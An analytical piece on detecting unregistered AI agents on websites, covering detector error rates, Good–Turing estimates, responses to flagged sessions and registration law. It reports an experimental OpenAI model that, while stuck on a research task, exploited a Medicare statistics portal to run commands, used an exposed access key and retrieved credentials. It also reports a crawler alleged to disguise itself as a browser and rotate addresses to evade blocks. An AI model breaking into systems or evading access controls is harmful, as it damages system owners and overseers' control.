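The coding-agent experiment provides usable error rates, if we take its registered models as stand-ins for registered agents. In OpenCode, the detector from Wang and colleagues falsely accepted 15% of unregistered samples and flagged the other 85% as unknown. It correctly accepted 75.83% of registered samples and either rejected or misnamed the other 24.17%. If it rejected all of that 24.17%, and a share $\pi$ of sessions comes from unregistered agents, Bayes' rule gives

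$$P(\text{unregistered} \mid \text{unknown}) = \frac{0.85\,\pi}{0.85\,\pi + 0.2417\,(1-\pi)}$$

At a base rate of 10%, 100 of 1,000 sessions are unregistered. The detector flags 85 of them, along with about 218 of the 900 registered sessions, so only 28% of its roughly 303 flags are correct.

| Sessions from unregistered agents | Unknown verdict is right, if the detector rejected all the other registered samples | The same, if it misnamed a third of them instead |
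|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% | 37% |
| 50% | 78% | 84% |

The middle column gives lower bounds because the detector didn't flag the registered samples it accepted under the wrong name. Fewer false flags make each flag more reliable, as the last column shows. But these bounds account only for uncertainty in the false-flag rate. The 85% comes from four unregistered models, all related to registered ones, and another unregistered model could be much harder to catch. If the detector flagged only 40% of such a model's sessions, the 28% would fall to 16%.

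An unknown verdict multiplies the odds that a session is unregistered by at least 0.85/0.2417, or about 3.5, whatever the base rate, which is weak evidence. For 90% of unknown verdicts to be correct when 10% of sessions are unregistered, the detector would have to keep catching 85% of unregistered sessions while falsely rejecting only about 1% of registered ones.

A stricter detector can make unknown verdicts less reliable. At the stricter setting that Wang and colleagues tried, which accepted 2.5% of unregistered samples and correctly accepted 59% of registered ones, the multiplier drops to about 2.4. At a base rate of 10%, an unknown verdict could be right just 21% of the time. Accepted sessions, however, become more reliable, since at most 0.5% of them would be unregistered, compared with about 2% at the OpenCode setting. A marketplace that wants to trust its acceptances should therefore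 choose a different threshold from one that wants to act on unknown verdicts.

### When a second verdict helps

If a visitor returns and gets another unknown verdict, the marketplace can multiply the odds again, provided the detector's errors are independent. With a base rate of 10%, the probability is 28% after one unknown verdict, 58% after two in a row, and 83% after three. With a base rate of 1%, it takes five unknown verdicts in a row to pass 80%.

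False rejections are unlikely to be independent, though. Agent 12 gets an unknown verdict because it is negotiating in Portuguese, and it will probably get another tomorrow for the same reason. Suppose a registered agent that has failed once fails again 70% of the time, while outsiders still fail 85% of the time. The second verdict multiplies the odds that the agent is an outsider by only 1.2, raising the probability from 28% to 32%.

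A second session helps most if it differs from the first in whatever might have caused a false rejection, such as the language or the type of purchase. Splitting one session into pieces doesn't create new evidence.

The marketplace must also know that the two sessions came from the same visitor. An account or a signature can establish that, but if an operator opens a new account each time, the marketplace has to start again from the base rate.

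### Estimating the base rate

The marketplace doesn't know $\pi$, but the share of flagged sessions contains some information about it. If a share $r$ of sessions gets an unknown verdict, the detector catches a share $d$ of outsiders and it falsely rejects a share $f$ of registered sessions, then

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With 303 flags in 1,000 sessions, $d = 0.85$ and $f = 0.2417$, the estimated base rate is 10%, as it should be. But if the false rejection rate $f$ is actually 16%, the estimate rises to about 21%. A marketplace should therefore measure $f$ on its own signed sessions before relying on this estimate. Even then, $d$ remains a guess for agents the marketplace has never seen.

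### How often do new agents turn up?

Good–Turing estimation deals with those unseen agents. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To estimate the chance that the next session comes from an agent the marketplace has never seen, count the agents seen exactly once and divide by the number of sessions:

$$\hat{P}(\text{new}) = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

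If 37 of 1,000 sessions come from agents seen only once, about 3.7% of the next sessions should come from agents that did not appear in the first 1,000. There will usually be fewer new agents than sessions from them, because some will visit more than once.

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 1,000 sessions and asking whether its agent appears among the other 999. For 37 of the sessions the answer is no, so each of those would have looked new if it had arrived last. More formally, if agent $i$ produces a share $p_i$ of all sessions, then

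$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the expected share of sessions from agents still unseen after $N-1$ sessions, which is almost the same as the share after $N$. The formula holds regardless of how many agents exist or how popular each one is.

The estimate's standard error is roughly $\sqrt{N_1+2N_2}/N$, where $N_2$ is the number of agents seen exactly twice. If there were 15 such agents, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 2.1% to 5.3%.

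Good–Turing also assumes that sessions are independent draws from a population that doesn't change, and agent traffic can violate both assumptions. When a developer releases a popular agent, it may account for a fifth of the traffic by the end of the week, which the previous week's counts could not have predicted. One agent that opens fifty sessions in an hour violates the independence assumption.

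The marketplace must also be able to tell whether two sessions come from the same agent, which is harder. If it counts accounts, an operator who opens a new account for every purchase looks like many agents, and the estimate is too high. Grouping sessions by fingerprint can make the estimate too low, because several agents that run the same model in the same harness may look like one. Signed sessions are the easiest to count, but an estimate from them covers only agents that sign.

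Agent 9 might be a registered agent that hadn't visited before, so 3.7% isn't an estimate of $\pi$. If the marketplace built its detector from those 1,000 sessions, 3.7% estimates the share of future sessions from agents the detector has no examples of, and the measured error rates may not apply to those future sessions.

### What to do with a flagged session

Let $L$ be the average loss from serving an unregistered agent and $C$ the loss from turning away a registered one. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged session is unregistered, refusing it is cheaper than serving it when

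$$pL > (1-p)\,C$$

When an unknown verdict is right 28% of the time, refusal is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than 2.6 times $C$. When it is right 3% of the time, $L$ has to be about 28 times $C$. A marketplace might then refuse a request to change the bank account that receives a seller's money, but it probably would not refuse a request to view a listing for a used laptop.

Refusing and serving are not the only options.

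| Response | Cost to a registered agent flagged by mistake | What an unregistered agent can still do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A lost sale and perhaps a lost customer | Nothing in this session | Serious harm that is hard to undo |
| Limit access | Smaller or slower orders | Anything within the limits | Sites where only a few actions are dangerous |
| Ask for a credential | A short delay, if the agent can sign | Nothing more until it answers, unless it has a stolen key | Registries whose agents mostly have keys |
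| Watch | Almost none | Everything, until someone steps in | Small or reversible harm |
| Collect samples and enrol | Almost none, but the marketplace stores more data | Everything, until someone steps in | Agents that come back often |

Asking for a credential is usually the best first step, because it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on the fingerprint. Of the 303 flagged sessions in the example, 218 came from registered agents. If 90% of those can produce a valid signature when asked, about 107 sessions remain, and 80% of them are unregistered. If only 20% can, 259 remain and 33% are unregistered.

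The marketplace can enroll an unregistered agent by storing its samples under a label such as "visitor A", without giving it a registry entry. A later match to visitor A is much more informative than another unknown verdict. But if the marketplace wrongly assumes that a flagged session is agent 12 behaving oddly and adds it to agent 12's samples, it may train the detector to accept an outsider.

A site can also base its response on the action instead of the session. The marketplace might let any agent read listings but require a signature to place an order or change payment details. An unknown verdict then has little effect by itself, which is appropriate for evidence that only multiplies the odds by 3.5.

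### Refusing by default

Instead of using a detector, some people would refuse every agent that can't prove it is registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission to act, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for it. If an agent places a fraudulent order and nobody can trace it to a person or company, the seller has nobody to sue.

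Refusal by default also gives operators a reason to register their agents. They have little reason to do so while unregistered agents can visit every site, and few agents signed their requests at the end of 2025. A rule based on credentials avoids the false flags of a behavioural test and puts the burden of proof on the operator, who knows what the agent is. But the rule only works where the site can tell agents from people, such as on an interface built for software.

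Small developers have the most obvious complaint about registration. A large company can register once with each of a hundred sites and assign staff to keep the entries up to date. A student with a home-made agent that compares laptop prices can't, even though the agent poses little risk. One shared registry would reduce the work, but its administrator would then decide who gets to use much of the web.

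A registry of models works poorly for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Every fine-tuned copy might need an entry, and the original developer often doesn't know who is running one. A registry of operators works better because whoever runs a copy can register, regardless of the model. A site that refuses agents whose fingerprints it doesn't recognize will most often turn away those running unusual open models, even if they are harmless, and may admit a harmful agent that runs a popular model in a common harness.

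Some object to a permanent identity on privacy grounds, because it lets sites combine their records of what a person's agent reads and buys. People can usually read a news site without giving a name, and they would lose that freedom if they sent an agent instead. Trusted intermediaries and anonymous credentials can reduce the problem, but both make it harder to link two visits to the same agent, which the marketplace must do to pool evidence.

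Technical design does the least to answer the objection that registration can be used against competitors. A shop with its own shopping agent can refuse to register a rival's and call the refusal a security measure. A network company that sells both bot protection and paid access for bots can do the same. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but someone outside the company would have to enforce them.

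These objections are strongest for reading public pages and weakest for moving money. So refusing unidentified agents by default seems reasonable for actions where a mistake nobody could trace would do serious harm, but excessive for opening a web page.

### Perplexity's undeclared visitors

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, a company that answers questions by searching the web with AI, of hiding some of its crawling. Site owners had complained that Perplexity still obtained their content after they had barred its declared crawlers. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, with instructions for all bots to stay out, and then asked Perplexity questions about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the pages.

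According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler visited, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and changed them when sites blocked it. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler and 20 to 25 million to the declared one. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

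Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, and is therefore more like a browser than a crawler that collects pages in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. If so, at most 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity were its own. The company warned of a two-tier internet in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a user's tools.

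The planted websites are good evidence that someone fetched their content for Perplexity, because it could hardly have reached Perplexity's answers otherwise. It doesn't matter much whether the company used its own servers or a supplier's. But the test can't show how many other requests came from Perplexity. The figure of 3 to 6 million depends on a fingerprint, and if the fingerprint belonged to a shared browser service, it would match all of that service's customers. Outsiders can't check the split between customers without BrowserBase's records.

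The case also depends on whether the registry lists operators or products. Perplexity was a registered operator with a declared crawler, so its undeclared visits would count as registered in the first kind of registry and unregistered in the second. Fingerprinting can't resolve whether an instruction meant for crawlers should bind a tool that fetches one page for one person, because that is a question about what site owners may forbid.

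### The Medicare portal

The other case involved an agent that nobody outside its developer could have enrolled. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

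Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timing from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

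At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Before the email arrived, agency staff might have found strange commands, an unexpected file and the network address that sent the requests, depending on what the server logged. None of these would have identified the model, because no outsider had reference samples of it and the public page required no credential.

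A fingerprint detector might well have returned "unknown", which would have been correct but nearly useless. People, scripts and agents can all visit a public statistics page, and hardly any of them would be on a list of registered agents, so an unknown verdict would almost always be right and would single out nobody. The useful warning was that a reporting page had started running commands. That should set off an alarm no matter who sends the commands, even if it is a registered agent with a perfect signature.

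OpenAI's agents reached other Australian sites in ways that would have further confused an observer. According to Gibson, some used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system. The key worked, but its use proved only that the sender had found it. Other agents collected statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing and download services. An observer might have seen those services' addresses instead of OpenAI's, the same problem Perplexity raised about BrowserBase.

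The operator's own records were much better evidence than anything the portal could have inferred, but they still took time to interpret. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, it had said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

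### Proposals to register agents by law

Australia's response puts the duties on developers. In November 2026, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly (Williams, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, one of which suggests a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. None of this is law yet. The government has set no timetable for legislation and plans further consultation first (EconoTimes, *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident*, 2026).

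These measures would not give websites a list to check visitors against. In a case like the Medicare breach, though, a duty to report quickly would probably have helped more than a register. OpenAI notified the agency about four weeks after recording the incident, and a reporting deadline could have removed most of that delay. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before the company noted the breach.

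Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would list AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check an agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it worked, and revoking the agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch. Government would have a role in an independent registry, and registration would be required to take part in the economy. This goes much further than Web Bot Auth, where an entry can be little more than a web address. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limitation, and they leave empirical testing and the necessary legislation as open questions.

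The EU's AI Act provides for a narrower kind of register, a database of high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Being able to click through a website doesn't make a system high-risk, so an ordinary shopping agent would have no entry. If a marketplace treated absence from that database as suspicious, it would flag nearly every agent that visited.

Once somebody has identified an agent's operator, holding that operator responsible doesn't require a register. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, and it didn't need a register entry to know whom to sue. Registration would help most when a victim has an agent's traffic but doesn't know who operates the agent. For that to work, the agent must carry proof of its entry, which operators who want to hide will not supply.

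If a law made it an offence to run an unregistered agent, an unknown verdict with the OpenCode error rates might justify a regulator asking an operator for its records, but not fining it. At a base rate of 10%, as many as 72 of every 100 flagged sessions could come from registered agents.
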